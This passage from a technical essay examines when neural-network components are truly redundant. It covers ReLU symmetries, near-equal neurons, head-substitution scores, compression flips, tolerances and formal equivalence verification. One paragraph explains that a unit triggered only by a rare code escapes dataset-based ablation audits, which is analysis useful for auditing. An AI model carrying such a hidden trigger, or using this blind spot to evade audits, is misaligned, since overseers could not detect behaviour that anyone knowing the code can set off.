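At $x = 2$ the right-hand side is $1 + 0 + 1 - 0 = 2$, and at $x = -1$ it is $1 + 1 + 0 - 2 = 0$. An engineer with a network that contains all four units could therefore delete the first and compensate exactly, on every input, by changing the outgoing weights of the other three and the constant at the output. Yet none of the four is idle, constant or a copy of another, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ outputs zero wherever $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is active. Replacing the first unit takes all three of the others, so in this example even exact compensation doesn't show that another single component does the same job.

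Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that, apart from the obvious changes such as reordering, rescaling and merging, this identity is the only source of alternative weights for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. One of the examples is a pair of networks with three units each:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1-1) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2-1) - 6$$

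$$\text{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1+1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2+1) - 10$$

The two networks give the same output on every input. On the input $(3, 1)$ both give −4, but the first network has one active unit, which contributes 2, and the second has two, which contribute 4 and 2. The function a network computes therefore doesn't determine which units are active on a given input.

With more layers, further possibilities arise. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) reports that in tanh networks of any depth the sign reversal remains the only source of redundancy, whereas in ReLU networks some function-preserving changes involve three or more layers at once. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which such changes come about:

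- A neuron may never be active, because the layers before it never produce the inputs it responds to.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together, in which case the weight between them has no effect.
- A later layer may flatten out distinctions that an earlier one made.
- The activations that reach a neuron may fill only part of the available space, so that different incoming weights give the same result.

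In the first two cases, the neuron or the weight could be removed without loss on any input, even though no other component would be performing its function. Only the last case includes duplication, since two identical neurons in one layer confine the activations to a smaller space.

These cases are not rare, at least before training. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of weights for each of several architectures and estimated the number of independent ways that small weight changes could alter each network's function. At depth 4, this number reached its maximum in 25% of networks of width 5, 48% of width 10 and 66% of width 15. At depth 6, the shares were only 1%, 3% and 5%. The method can underestimate the number, so the true shares may be higher. Ramakrishnan's pair of networks contradicts a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues use to prove that some networks have no extra redundancy.

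Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show by a different method that such networks exist for every architecture with at least two units in its input and hidden layers. They also construct networks in which no neuron is dispensable but many different settings of the weights give the same function. Being able to change the weights without changing the function therefore doesn't guarantee that any neuron can be removed. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, find signs that small trained networks have similar redundancy spread over combinations of weights, which deleting single weights or neurons doesn't reveal.

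### Nearly equal neurons with large weights

Since trained neurons seldom match exactly, an engineer would usually have to merge neurons that nearly match. Let two neurons have incoming weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, outgoing weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the activation function $\sigma$. Merging the second into the first changes the output by

$$a_2\big[\sigma(w_1 x) - \sigma(w_2 x)\big]$$

For tanh, ReLU and similar functions, whose slope never exceeds 1, this is at most $|a_2|\,|w_1 - w_2|\,|x|$. A small difference between the incoming weights has little effect if the outgoing weight is moderate, but it can matter if the outgoing weight is large.

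Martinelli and colleagues found that training often produces this combination. They describe "channels to infinity", regions of weight space along which the loss falls extremely slowly. As training moves along such a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. To see what the pair computes, write

$$w_1 = w + \varepsilon, \quad w_2 = w - \varepsilon, \quad a_1 = \frac{c}{2} + \frac{a}{2\varepsilon}, \quad a_2 = \frac{c}{2} - \frac{a}{2\varepsilon}$$

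The sum of the two contributions then becomes

$$\frac{c}{2}\Big[\sigma\big((w+\varepsilon)x\big) + \sigma\big((w-\varepsilon)x\big)\Big] + a\,\frac{\sigma\big((w+\varepsilon)x\big) - \sigma\big((w-\varepsilon)x\big)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The fraction is a difference quotient. It gives the change in $\sigma$ as the incoming weight goes from $w - \varepsilon$ to $w + \varepsilon$, divided by the length of that step. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the quotient approaches the derivative with respect to the weight, which is $x\,\sigma'(wx)$, and the pair approaches

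$$c\,\sigma(wx) + a x\,\sigma'(wx)$$

The first term is an ordinary neuron. The second is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input, $ax$, by a gate, $\sigma'(wx)$. When $\sigma$ is softplus, $\sigma(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU, the gate rises from 0 to 1 as $wx$ increases.

For example, if the activation is softplus and $w = 1$, $c = 0$, $a = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the incoming weights are 1.01 and 0.99, and the outgoing weights are 50 and −50.

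| Input $x$ | Activations | Contributions | Sum | Gated linear unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.125, 0.129 | 6.23, −6.47 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0.693, 0.693 | 34.66, −34.66 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.145, 2.109 | 107.23, −105.47 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

Almost any comparison of the two neurons' activations or incoming weights would class them as copies. But if they were merged by the rule for exact duplicates, their outgoing weights would add up to 0 and the pair's contribution would vanish. All of the pair's useful output comes from the small difference between the neurons. Because that difference isn't exactly zero, the pair is consistent with the kind of result that Sussmann proved. Neither neuron could compute the gated unit alone, so both are necessary.

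Martinelli and colleagues trained networks from ordinary random weights and reached such channels with substantial probability on every dataset they tried. This happened more often when the target function was rough. Most of these networks used softplus, but channels also appeared with other smooth activation functions. In networks with three hidden layers, they occurred in every layer, and some involved more than two neurons. Common training methods stop making progress near the entrance of a channel, where the weights are still finite and the result looks like an ordinary flat minimum, but the pair already approximates a gated unit there. The evidence comes from small networks trained on regression tasks. Martinelli and colleagues expect to find channels in large models too but haven't yet measured how common they are.

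### Scaling a substitute

Chen and colleagues call their measure for attention heads, the fraction of the damage that a substitute repairs, Conditional Functional Substitutability. To find out whether head $j$ can replace head $i$ on an input $x$, they close the gate of head $i$, set the gate of head $j$ to a scale $\alpha$, and leave the other gates at 1. The score is

$$S_{i \to j}(x) = 1 - \frac{\min_\alpha D\big(y(x),\; y^{\,i \leftarrow j,\alpha}(x)\big)}{D\big(y(x),\; y^{-i}(x)\big)}$$

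Here $y$ is the intact output, $y^{-i}$ is the output without head $i$, and $y^{\,i \leftarrow j,\alpha}$ is the output with head $i$ closed and head $j$ scaled by $\alpha$. $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, in this case with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is 1 if scaling head $j$ repairs all the damage and 0 if no scale does better than leaving head $j$ alone. In the comparisons of model families, the search covered scales from 0 to 3.

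Exact duplicates receive the maximum score. If the neuron with outgoing weight 2 in the first example is removed, scaling the other by 5/3 restores the output on every input. The half-copies that appeared necessary under single ablations also count as replaceable by this score, since doubling one makes up for the loss of the other.

A hypothetical network with two outputs shows why the score depends on the direction of the replacement and on the input. Head $i$ adds 1 to the first output, head $j$ adds 1 to each, and a later layer caps the second at 1. The intact outputs are 2 and 1. Without head $i$, doubling head $j$ restores the first output to 2 and the cap keeps the second at 1, so the repair is complete. Without head $j$, the outputs are 1 and 0. Doubling head $i$ raises the first to 2 but leaves the second at 0, so it repairs only half of the damage, measured by the sum of the errors.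 On another input, head $j$ might add only ½ to the second output. Doubling it to replace head $i$ would then raise that output from ½ to 1, so this repair would be incomplete too.

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues removed six heads from each of 12 layers of an image classifier, one at a time, on 12 images. Each removed head had five possible substitutes. They varied whether the substitute and the scale were the best ones for each image:

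| Substitute | Scale | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Not adjusted to the image | 0.0015 |
| Best for each image | Not adjusted to the image | 0.12 |
| Fixed | Best for each image | 0.22 |
| Best for each image | Best for each image | 0.37 |

In the top row, one substitute head at one scale must serve for all inputs. This condition comes closest to merging duplicates, and it recovered almost nothing. If these heads had included many copies of one another, a well-chosen fixed substitute should have done much better. When the head and scale could be chosen freely, the substitute repaired 37% of the damage on average. That is an upper limit for these candidates, because the experimenters made the choice after seeing which head and scale worked best.

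Removal alone shifted the predictions by an average divergence of 0.0115, and the best substitute reduced this to 0.0038, a fall of about two thirds. This is a larger repair than the 37% figure, which gives every head and image the same weight, so substitutes must have worked better where removal did more damage.

Resemblance to the removed head was almost useless for finding a good substitute, since the correlations reported earlier were near zero. Taylor importance, a gradient-based measure, did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.24. It uses the slope of the loss at the fully open gate to estimate how much the loss would change if the gate closed, without removing anything. It doesn't compare the candidate with the removed head, so the correlation may mean only that scaling an influential head can change the output in more useful ways.

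The best substitute also varied from image to image. In a test on 32 images, the most frequent winner for a given head was the best choice on only 31% of them (the median across heads). If the winner had been picked at random from the five candidates each time, the most frequent one would still have won on about 29%. Chen and colleagues argue that the variation isn't noise, because 83% of the choices stayed the same when an image's colours were changed slightly, and 50% did when it was flipped. Between different images, only 17% of the choices matched, which is no better than chance. The full tables of scores still had a correlation of 0.33 between images, so some heads were better substitutes than others across images. But there is little sign of fixed pairs in which one head can reliably replace another.

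Substitution becomes easier in larger models. In Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, the average score of the best substitute rose steadily with size:

| Model | Best of all candidates | Best of two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 3 billion | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 14 billion | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Scores may rise with model size because a larger model offers more candidates to choose from. But the scores in the last column, which were measured on 32 short texts with only two candidates allowed, also rise. In a family of image classifiers, the scores with two candidates fell before they rose.

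Greater size doesn't always have this effect. Chen and colleagues trained small language models of different shapes. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 as they doubled the width but fell slightly as they doubled the depth. They also divided the same number of parameters into 6, 12 or 24 heads per layer. The score was 0.20 with 6 heads and 0.26 with 24, so it depends partly on the number of heads per layer.

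### What the score leaves open

The score is defined only when a removal does enough damage, because otherwise it would be close to zero divided by zero. The cut-off is low, at $10^{-5}$. In the experiment with 12 images, all 864 combinations of head and image passed it, including some that an engineer with a looser tolerance might have called loss-neutral. But removals that change nothing at all, which are the ones in dispute, get no score.

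Four of the small networks from this and earlier sections show how the score behaves. The difference between outputs is the absolute error, and the scale can range from 0 to 3. The input is 1 for the half-copies.

| Network | Error without the first component | Best scale for the second | Score | First alone | Second alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full copies, total capped at 1 | 0 | – | undefined | 1 | 1 |
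| Two half-copies | ½ | 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Postage of 3 added to a price of 10 | 3 | 1.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| The near-equal neurons, at $x = 2$ | 107.23 | 0 | 0.98 | 107.23 | −105.47 |

The capped copies share a function but get no score. The price has nothing in common with the postage, yet it gets a perfect score as a substitute because multiplying 10 by 1.3 happens to give the right total. Choosing a new scale for each input hides this coincidence. An order with a different price would need a different scale, so requiring the same scale for every input would expose it.

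In the last row, switching off the second neuron gives 98% recovery. That neuron had been cancelling most of the first neuron's contribution, so with the first one gone it only does harm. A high score with a scale below 1 can therefore mean that the supposed substitute was counteracting the component it was meant to replace. Reports of the score should include the scale.

A model with a thousand output classes is harder to repair by accident than a network with one output, but being free to adjust the substitute's scale still accounts for a good part of the recovery that Chen and colleagues found. When they adjusted the scale for each image but chose the substitute head at random, by the size or closeness of its contribution, by importance, or once for all images, recovery was between 0.20 and 0.26. Choosing the best substitute for each image raised it to 0.37, and only this increase depends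 on which head is used as the substitute.

A head scaled to 1.3 times its normal strength is no longer the same component that was in the intact network. In the example, multiplying the price by 1.3 restores the total, but any other part of the network that uses the price would now get 13 instead of 10. The score therefore measures whether an edited network could do without head $i$, which is different from whether head $j$ already covers for it.

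That may be enough for an engineer, since compressing a model means editing it. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the scores from the model's internal state, and used the predictions to choose which three of the 12 heads in a classifier's last layer to keep for each image. The classifier's predictions differed 43% less from the original ones than when they kept the three heads with the highest Taylor importance. Scores for pairs alone were not enough, because two removed heads may need the same substitute. Training the predictor on the effects of removing several heads together improved the choice.

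The comparison in the definition of a shared job, where each component works alone at its normal strength, covers the disputed case. The last two columns of the table give its results. It doesn't require rescaling a component, and it works even when removing one component does no damage. By this comparison, the capped copies do the same job as each other, and so do the half-copies, while the price and the postage do different jobs, as do the two near-equal neurons. It is stricter than the score in one way, because it also counts copies with outgoing weights of 3 and 2 as doing different jobs. An experimenter who wants to count those as doing the same job can allow rescaling, but the scale must be the same for every input.

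### Exchanging values between inputs

Two components can pass this comparison on every input and still carry different information. Take again the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose one component provides the name of the person who receives the drink, and another indicates whether that person is named first or second. A later layer can produce the answer from either. The network then answers correctly on every sentence of this form, whichever of the two components the experimenter silences.

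An interchange intervention can distinguish them. The experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces a component's value with the value it has on a second input, called the donor. For example, the donor could be "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", where the answer is "Paul", the second name.

| Value given to the working component | Name component alone | Place component alone |
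|---|---|---|
| Its own | Mary | Mary |
| The donor's | Paul | John |

With the donor's value, the name component makes the network answer "Paul", who doesn't appear in the original sentence. The place component supplies "second", so the network answers "John", the second name in the original sentence. The two components had seemed to do the same thing only because the name and place always came from the same sentence.

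In the notation of the definition of a shared job, the stricter requirement is

$$F_x\big(a_i(x'),\, r_j\big) = F_x\big(r_i,\, a_j(x')\big) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } x' \text{ in } X$$

where $x'$ is the donor. The original definition is the special case $x' = x$. Whether one should insist on the stricter version depends on the purpose. As a safeguard against failure, the place component is as good as a copy of the name component. A researcher who wants to know how the network represents the answer would be wrong to treat them as one.

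Resample ablation draws the donor input at random, but in an interchange the experimenter chooses it so that different hypotheses about the component predict different outputs. Yavuz ran a test of this kind by swapping neuron values between questions about capital cities. If a neuron carried the capital, swapping its value should have changed the answer to the donor question's capital.

Interchanges avoid the difficulty with rescaling because each component only takes values that it takes in normal operation. Li and Janson's warning about misleading replacement values still applies, because an interchange may put a value into a context where it never normally occurs. If two components give different outputs after an interchange, this may be because one of them fits the new context less well.

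The other component must stay inactive during the test. If name and place were both present and only one came from the donor, the later layer would receive contradictory answers, and the output would show which one has more influence on that layer. For a dormant backup, the experimenter must also record the value on the donor with the main component removed. Otherwise, the experimenter would copy the backup's inactive value into the original run.

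## What a test on a dataset can establish

An exchange of values can separate two components that agree on every single input, but only if the dataset contains inputs that set them apart. Let two components read different inputs, and let

$$y = \min(1,\, A + B), \qquad A = x_1, \quad B = x_2$$

This could describe the alarm with two detectors, where $x_1$ is 1 if there is smoke and $x_2$ is 1 if there is heat. The dataset contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so smoke and heat always come together in it. Zero ablation gives these outputs:

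| Input | In the dataset? | Intact | Without $A$ | Without $B$ | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the two inputs in the dataset, $A$ and $B$ pass every test for a shared job. Removing either one changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output on $(1,1)$ to 0. Replacing $A$'s value with $B$'s has no effect, because the two values are equal. They also pass the stricter test. If we keep only one component and give it the value it has on the other input, the output is the same whether we keep $A$ or $B$. But on $(1,0)$, which is not in the dataset, removing $A$ changes the output and removing $B$ does not.

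No further test on these data could distinguish the first network from a second one in which $A$ and $B$ both read $x_1$ and so are duplicates. On $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, each component has the same value in both networks, and the later layer is the same. Any ablation, rescaling or exchange of values that uses only these inputs must therefore give the same result in both. The experimenter can even create the missing combination inside the network by giving $A$ its value from $(1,1)$ and $B$ its value from $(0,0)$. The output is 1 in both networks. This shows what the later layer does when $A$ and $B$ differ, but not whether any input makes them differ.

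A test is dataset-bounded if its result depends only on the inputs in a finite sample. Reading the weights is not dataset-bounded, and in this small network it would immediately show that $A$ and $B$ have different sources. In a deep network, the weights are much harder to interpret, and many layers may lie between the inputs and the component.

A finite sample can determine what components compute on every input if the experimenter knows enough about them beforehand. Suppose each component computes a weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its values on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are then its two weights, which determine its value on every other input. The input $(1,1)$ alone can't distinguish $A$ from $B$, because it gives only the sum of the weights, which is 1 for both. Experimenters seldom know this much about components deep inside a trained network.

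### Inputs outside the sample

Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee, but it needs no assumption about the components. Call an input a disagreement if $A$ alone and $B$ alone produce different outputs on it, and let $p$ be the share of disagreements in the source that supplies the inputs. The chance that $n$ independent draws include no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is at least 5% only if $p$ is no larger than

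$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 10,000 draws contain no disagreement, it bounds the rate at 0.03% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced such a clean sample less than one time in twenty. A rate of 0.03% still allows 300,000 disagreements in a billion uses.

The draws have to be independent. A million tokens from a thousand documents don't count as a million independent draws, because tokens from one document share a topic and a style. The experimenter must also choose the components before looking at the results. If each of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small disagreed on 0.03% of inputs, about 500 pairs would show no disagreement in 10,000 draws, and a researcher who reported only those pairs would be reporting a result of chance. About 25 of them would pass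 again on a fresh sample of the same size.

The bound also no longer applies when the inputs change. In a workshop where fires flare up at once, smoke or heat might occur without the other in one record out of 10,000. In a furniture store, where many fires smoulder for hours, this might happen in most fires. A workshop sample with no such cases therefore gives no bound for the store.

A unit that acts only on a rare trigger is hard to detect with a test on a dataset. Suppose a unit changes a language model's answer only when the text contains a particular code, which happens in one text out of ten million. A sample of 10,000 texts has a one in a thousand chance of including the code. If the code is missing, the test can't distinguish the unit from one that does nothing. The experimenter would need about 30 million texts to have a 95% chance of seeing the code at least once. The code's rarity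 in ordinary text also gives no protection if someone who knows it can type it at will.

Geneticists met the same problem when they deleted genes. About 80% of yeast genes can be deleted one at a time with no obvious effect on yeast grown in a rich medium. When researchers tested the deletion strains in 1,144 assays with different chemicals and environmental stresses, 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since an effect can be measurable without being obvious, and more assays give more chances of finding one. Still, deleting most of the genes that seemed dispensable in rich medium affected growth under other conditions, which growing more colonies in rich medium would not have revealed.

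If deleting a gene affects yeast under stress, the other genes don't fully compensate for its loss in that condition. This result doesn't establish what happens in rich medium, where other genes may compensate for the loss or the yeast may not need the missing gene's function.

*Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* describes a screen of 3,509 non-essential genes in 131 conditions with different nutrients, drugs and kinds of stress. The researchers also combined some conditions, because a combination can reveal an effect that neither condition reveals alone. A dataset used to test a neural network can lack such combinations. It may contain plenty of computer code and French text but no code with French comments, so removing a component that matters only for such code would cause no loss on the test.

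### Changes that cancel in an average

A removal may leave the loss the same even when it changes the answer on some inputs in the dataset. Suppose the alarm's records include a smouldering fire and a piece of burnt toast, both of which produce smoke without heat.

| Event | Input | Right answer | Intact | Without $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing burns | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open fire | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
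| Smouldering fire | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Burnt toast | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The intact network gives one false alarm in the four records, and the network without $A$ misses one fire, so the average squared error is 0.25 in both cases. Removing $A$ is therefore loss-neutral even at a tolerance of zero, although it changes half the answers.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measures how often changes cancel in this way when language models are compressed, for instance by storing the weights with less precision. It compares compressed models with their originals and calls a changed answer a flip. In most cases, accuracy moved by 2% or less, but 5% or more of the answers could flip, and under some methods the share reached 13.6%. Models with many flips were also significantly worse than the originals in conversations of several turns, even though their accuracy was similar.

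The largest count is in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of items that went from right to wrong or wrong to right was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were exactly equal, and in 128 of those the models still got different items right.

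In the most extreme of these cases, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. Singh warns that this case isn't typical and that equal numbers are more likely to occur by chance on a short test. Across all 145 comparisons with equal accuracy, the median share of changed items was 7.2%. These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so the share of answers that changed may have been higher.

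Better compression reduced both the change in accuracy and the share of changed items. Singh compared older models, compressed by members of the public, with newer releases from a single vendor. The medians of both measures were nearly three times smaller in the newer group. In both groups, the median share of changed items was a little over five times the median change in accuracy.

Some flips occur even when the model hasn't changed. Switching the software that runs the model, restarting it, or changing how many inputs it processes together can cause them, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the flips beyond these. An experimenter who counts flips after an ablation needs the same kind of baseline.

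Compression changes many weights slightly, while an ablation silences one component completely, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how many answers a harmless ablation typically changes. But the cancellation applies to ablation too, because it comes from averaging and would affect any comparison of two networks by accuracy or average error.

Whether changed answers matter when accuracy stays the same depends on the use. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points to systems that need exact agreement with the original model, such as those that store its outputs for reuse or check a new version against an old one. Someone who only wants as many right answers as before can accept new errors if an equal number of old ones are corrected. The changed answers are the relevant evidence on whether another component does the removed component's job,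 which is a reason to measure the loss against the intact network's outputs, as the behavioural loss does.

### Differences below the tolerance

Comparing outputs one by one still requires a tolerance, because removing a component that does anything at all usually changes the numbers a little. Let the alarm's output contain a faint trace of the smoke detector:

$$y = \min(1,\, A + B) + 0.1A$$

On $(1,1)$, removing $A$ now changes the output from 1.1 to 1. The squared difference is 0.01 on that input and 0.005 on average over the two inputs in the original dataset. $A$ is removable at a tolerance of 0.01 but not at 0.001.

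Small differences can also add up. If ten components each contributed $0.1x_1$, removing any one of them would raise the loss by 0.005, but removing all ten would raise it by 0.5. A tolerance on an average also doesn't distinguish small differences on every input from large differences on a few. An average squared difference of 0.0001 could mean that every output is off by 0.01, or that one output in 10,000 is off by 1.

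In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) give a case in which the tolerance determines whether one neuron can replace another. They used a published simulation of the nerve cells that control walking in a fly. Earlier researchers had found that 148 of its 4,604 neurons were enough to produce the walking rhythm: one neuron that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons, and three interneurons, which carry signals between other neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues scored the rhythm from 0 to 1 and defined damage as the fall in this score, averaged over 32 random settings of the simulation's parameters that they had not used in their search.

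| Neurons kept besides the stimulus and motor neurons | Average damage | Sufficient at 0.05? | Sufficient at 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277, 617 and 1167 (the published circuit) | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| 277 and 617 | 0.912 | No | No |
| 277, 617 and 86 | 0.078 | No | Yes |
| A different set of four | 0.090 | No | Yes |

At a tolerance of 0.05, they found only one sufficient set of this size, and neuron 1167 was indispensable in it. At 0.10, there were at least three, and neuron 86 could replace 1167. The simulation was the same at both tolerances. Their searches didn't cover every combination, so there may be other sufficient sets at either tolerance.

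Under the least favourable of the 32 settings, the published circuit's damage was 0.332, about 20 times its average. Adding neuron 86 to the circuit reduced this to 0.004. The circuit passes without neuron 86, but the neuron limits the damage under difficult settings. A researcher who looked only at which neurons the task strictly requires would have missed this. The circuit met the published criterion for walking in all 32 settings, but so few trials only put an upper bound of about 9% on the failure rate.

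The choice of task also affected which neurons the search kept. Mahdavi and colleagues ran the same search with a different criterion, which depended on how many motor neurons took part in the rhythm. Besides the stimulus and motor neurons, the search kept ten neurons for the original task and four for the new one. The smaller number is unsurprising because the new task was easier, but one of the four neurons was not among the original ten.

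Since a tolerance can decide the result, the experimenter should set it before seeing the data. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had stated a margin in advance. Nor is it enough that a test finds no significant difference, because a small test may be unable to find one. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof: the data must rule out a difference larger than the margin $m$ in either direction. If the two models are in fact equally accurate, the number of items that gives an 80% chance of passing, at the usual 5% error level, is about

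$$n = \left(\frac{2.93}{m}\right)^2 d$$

where $d$ is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. With $d$ at its median of 12%, a margin of two percentage points requires about 2,600 items and a margin of one point about 10,300. Singh uses 2.4865 in place of 2.93 and arrives at 1,855 and 7,420, but with so few items the chance of passing is only about 60%. Passing would show only that the two accuracies are close. The models could still differ on 12% of the items.

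### Proofs over a whole region

Formal verification does away with the sample and considers every input in a region at once. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use two standards for comparing networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ over a region $X$. The networks are $\varepsilon$-equivalent if

$$\lVert f_1(x) - f_2(x) \rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

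and two classifiers are Top-1 equivalent if they choose the same class for every $x$ in $X$. A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee the same choice. If a classifier's scores for two classes move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each has changed by only 0.02, but the other class now wins.

A network with one component held at a constant is still a network, so a verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) can compare it with the intact one. It can also compare the network in which only $A$ works with the one in which only $B$ works. This second comparison is the one used to define a shared job, but it covers a whole region of inputs instead of a list of examples.

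For the alarm, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ take any value between 0 and 1. Removing $A$ lowers the output by

$$\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2) - x_2 = \min(x_1,\, 1 - x_2)$$

The difference equals 1 at $(1,0)$, so a verifier could return that input, which the dataset lacked, as a counterexample. If we restrict the region to inputs whose coordinates both lie within 0.1 of a data point, the difference is at most 0.1, because $x_1$ is small near $(0,0)$ and $1 - x_2$ is small near $(1,1)$. A proof of this bound would be correct but would not cover $(1,0)$. Teuber and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work because its guarantees held only for small parts of the input space, such as the areas around chosen data points.

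Their verifier starts with a simple geometric shape that encloses the region. It calculates a shape that contains everything the first layer can produce from those inputs, then does the same for each later layer. When the input to a ReLU unit may be either positive or negative, the verifier has to enlarge the shape to be sure that it contains all possible outputs. These enlargements accumulate, and if the final shape is too large to prove equivalence, the verifier cuts the region in half and starts again on each part.

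In differential verification, the program also tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. If both networks' outputs range from 0 to 1, those ranges alone show only that the outputs differ by at most 1, even if they never differ by more than 0.01. Tracking the difference can give a much tighter bound when the two networks have similar weights. The method may suit ablation, since an ablated network shares nearly all its weights with the original. However, Teuber and colleagues tested it on pruned networks, some of which had been trained further.

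*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding $\varepsilon$-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues prove the same for Top-1 equivalence. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running both networks on it, but every known method for ruling out all counterexamples requires computation that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network with 100 hidden ReLU units could have up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, patterns of active and inactive units, and the two networks' outputs might differ under any of them.

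Proving that two networks are equivalent can be easier in typical cases than in the worst case. In one set of comparisons between classifiers of handwritten digits, Teuber and colleagues' verifier proved $\varepsilon$-equivalence 352 times. The best of the other tools did so 175 times, but it found more counterexamples, 110 against 62. The remaining tests used networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and for classifying particle jets at CERN. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model.

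A larger region also makes the claim more likely to be false. Teuber and colleagues note that pruning a network always changes its behaviour somewhere, so full Top-1 equivalence over a large region is typically impossible to prove. They propose a weaker standard, which requires the same class only where the original network gives its top class a probability of at least $\delta$, for example 0.9. Any change is permitted on inputs below that threshold. On the particle data, their verifier proved 77 claims of this weaker kind, and a leading general-purpose verifier proved 18.

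*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses these methods to find circuits. Its algorithms can certify that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. They can also certify that the two agree across a region of replacement values for the components outside the circuit, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of ablation. In experiments on vision models, these circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by standard methods.

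Text is harder to handle this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, too many to list. A verifier could instead check a continuous region around the numbers that represent one text, but most points in that region would correspond to no text. Even a successful proof would cover only the chosen region.

### Equivalence relative to stated inputs

Those who equate redundancy with removability can answer that this is true of every claim about function. The functions $x$ and $|x|$ differ on negative numbers but agree on lengths, so a surveyor may use either. Two hydraulic pumps that freeze at different temperatures still back each other up in the weather the aircraft flies in. The definition of a shared job also has a range $X$, and anyone who finds a dataset too narrow has to say which inputs should count. Requiring agreement on every conceivable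 input would probably disqualify most components that engineers and researchers want to call redundant. Mahdavi and colleagues say that their results hold only relative to a simulator, a task, a way of testing and a search budget, which makes the results easier to use.

The reply is sound for claims that state which inputs they cover. It is still disputed how far a claim can extend beyond the tested inputs, and that depends on why the components agreed. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two wires from one switch. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ then occur only if a wire fails, so $A$ and $B$ do the same job in normal operation. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead indicate smoke and heat, a smouldering fire will eventually produce smoke without much heat, and the two inputs will differ. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so the experimenter needs other evidence to tell whether the agreement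 is built into the source of the inputs or is an accident of the sample.

Sometimes the range of possible inputs is small enough to test completely. A network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 possible inputs. If an experimenter tries them all and the outputs before and after the removal never disagree, the result holds for the network's whole task. Testing 10,000 random texts would have given only an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of disagreement.

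For most networks, the range of inputs is far larger than any sample, so a stated equivalence supports only limited conclusions. For example, an experimenter might choose two components, $A$ and $B$, and a tolerance, then draw 10,000 texts independently from those that a model receives in use. If the outputs of the intact network, the network without $A$ and the network without $B$ agree within the tolerance on every text, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that they would agree on all but at most 0.03% of such texts. An engineer who can accept errors at that rate may delete either $A$ or $B$, as long as the model's use stays the same. Justifying the deletion of both would require a joint ablation, as would the claim that $A$ and $B$ perform the same function, because two idle components would also have passed the test.

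From this result, the engineer can't assume that the deletion will be harmless for users with different needs, and an auditor can't rule out a behaviour in $A$ that a rare trigger might set off. Singh recommends that researchers publish the result for each item along with the average. A reader with a different use in mind could then find the inputs most relevant to it and check whether the networks agreed on them.

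## Redundancy among sets of weights

The tests so far silence a neuron, a head or a larger block and leave every weight as it was. A network can also have room to spare that no such part displays, because it lies in a combination of weights that can change together without changing the output. The smallest example has two weights:

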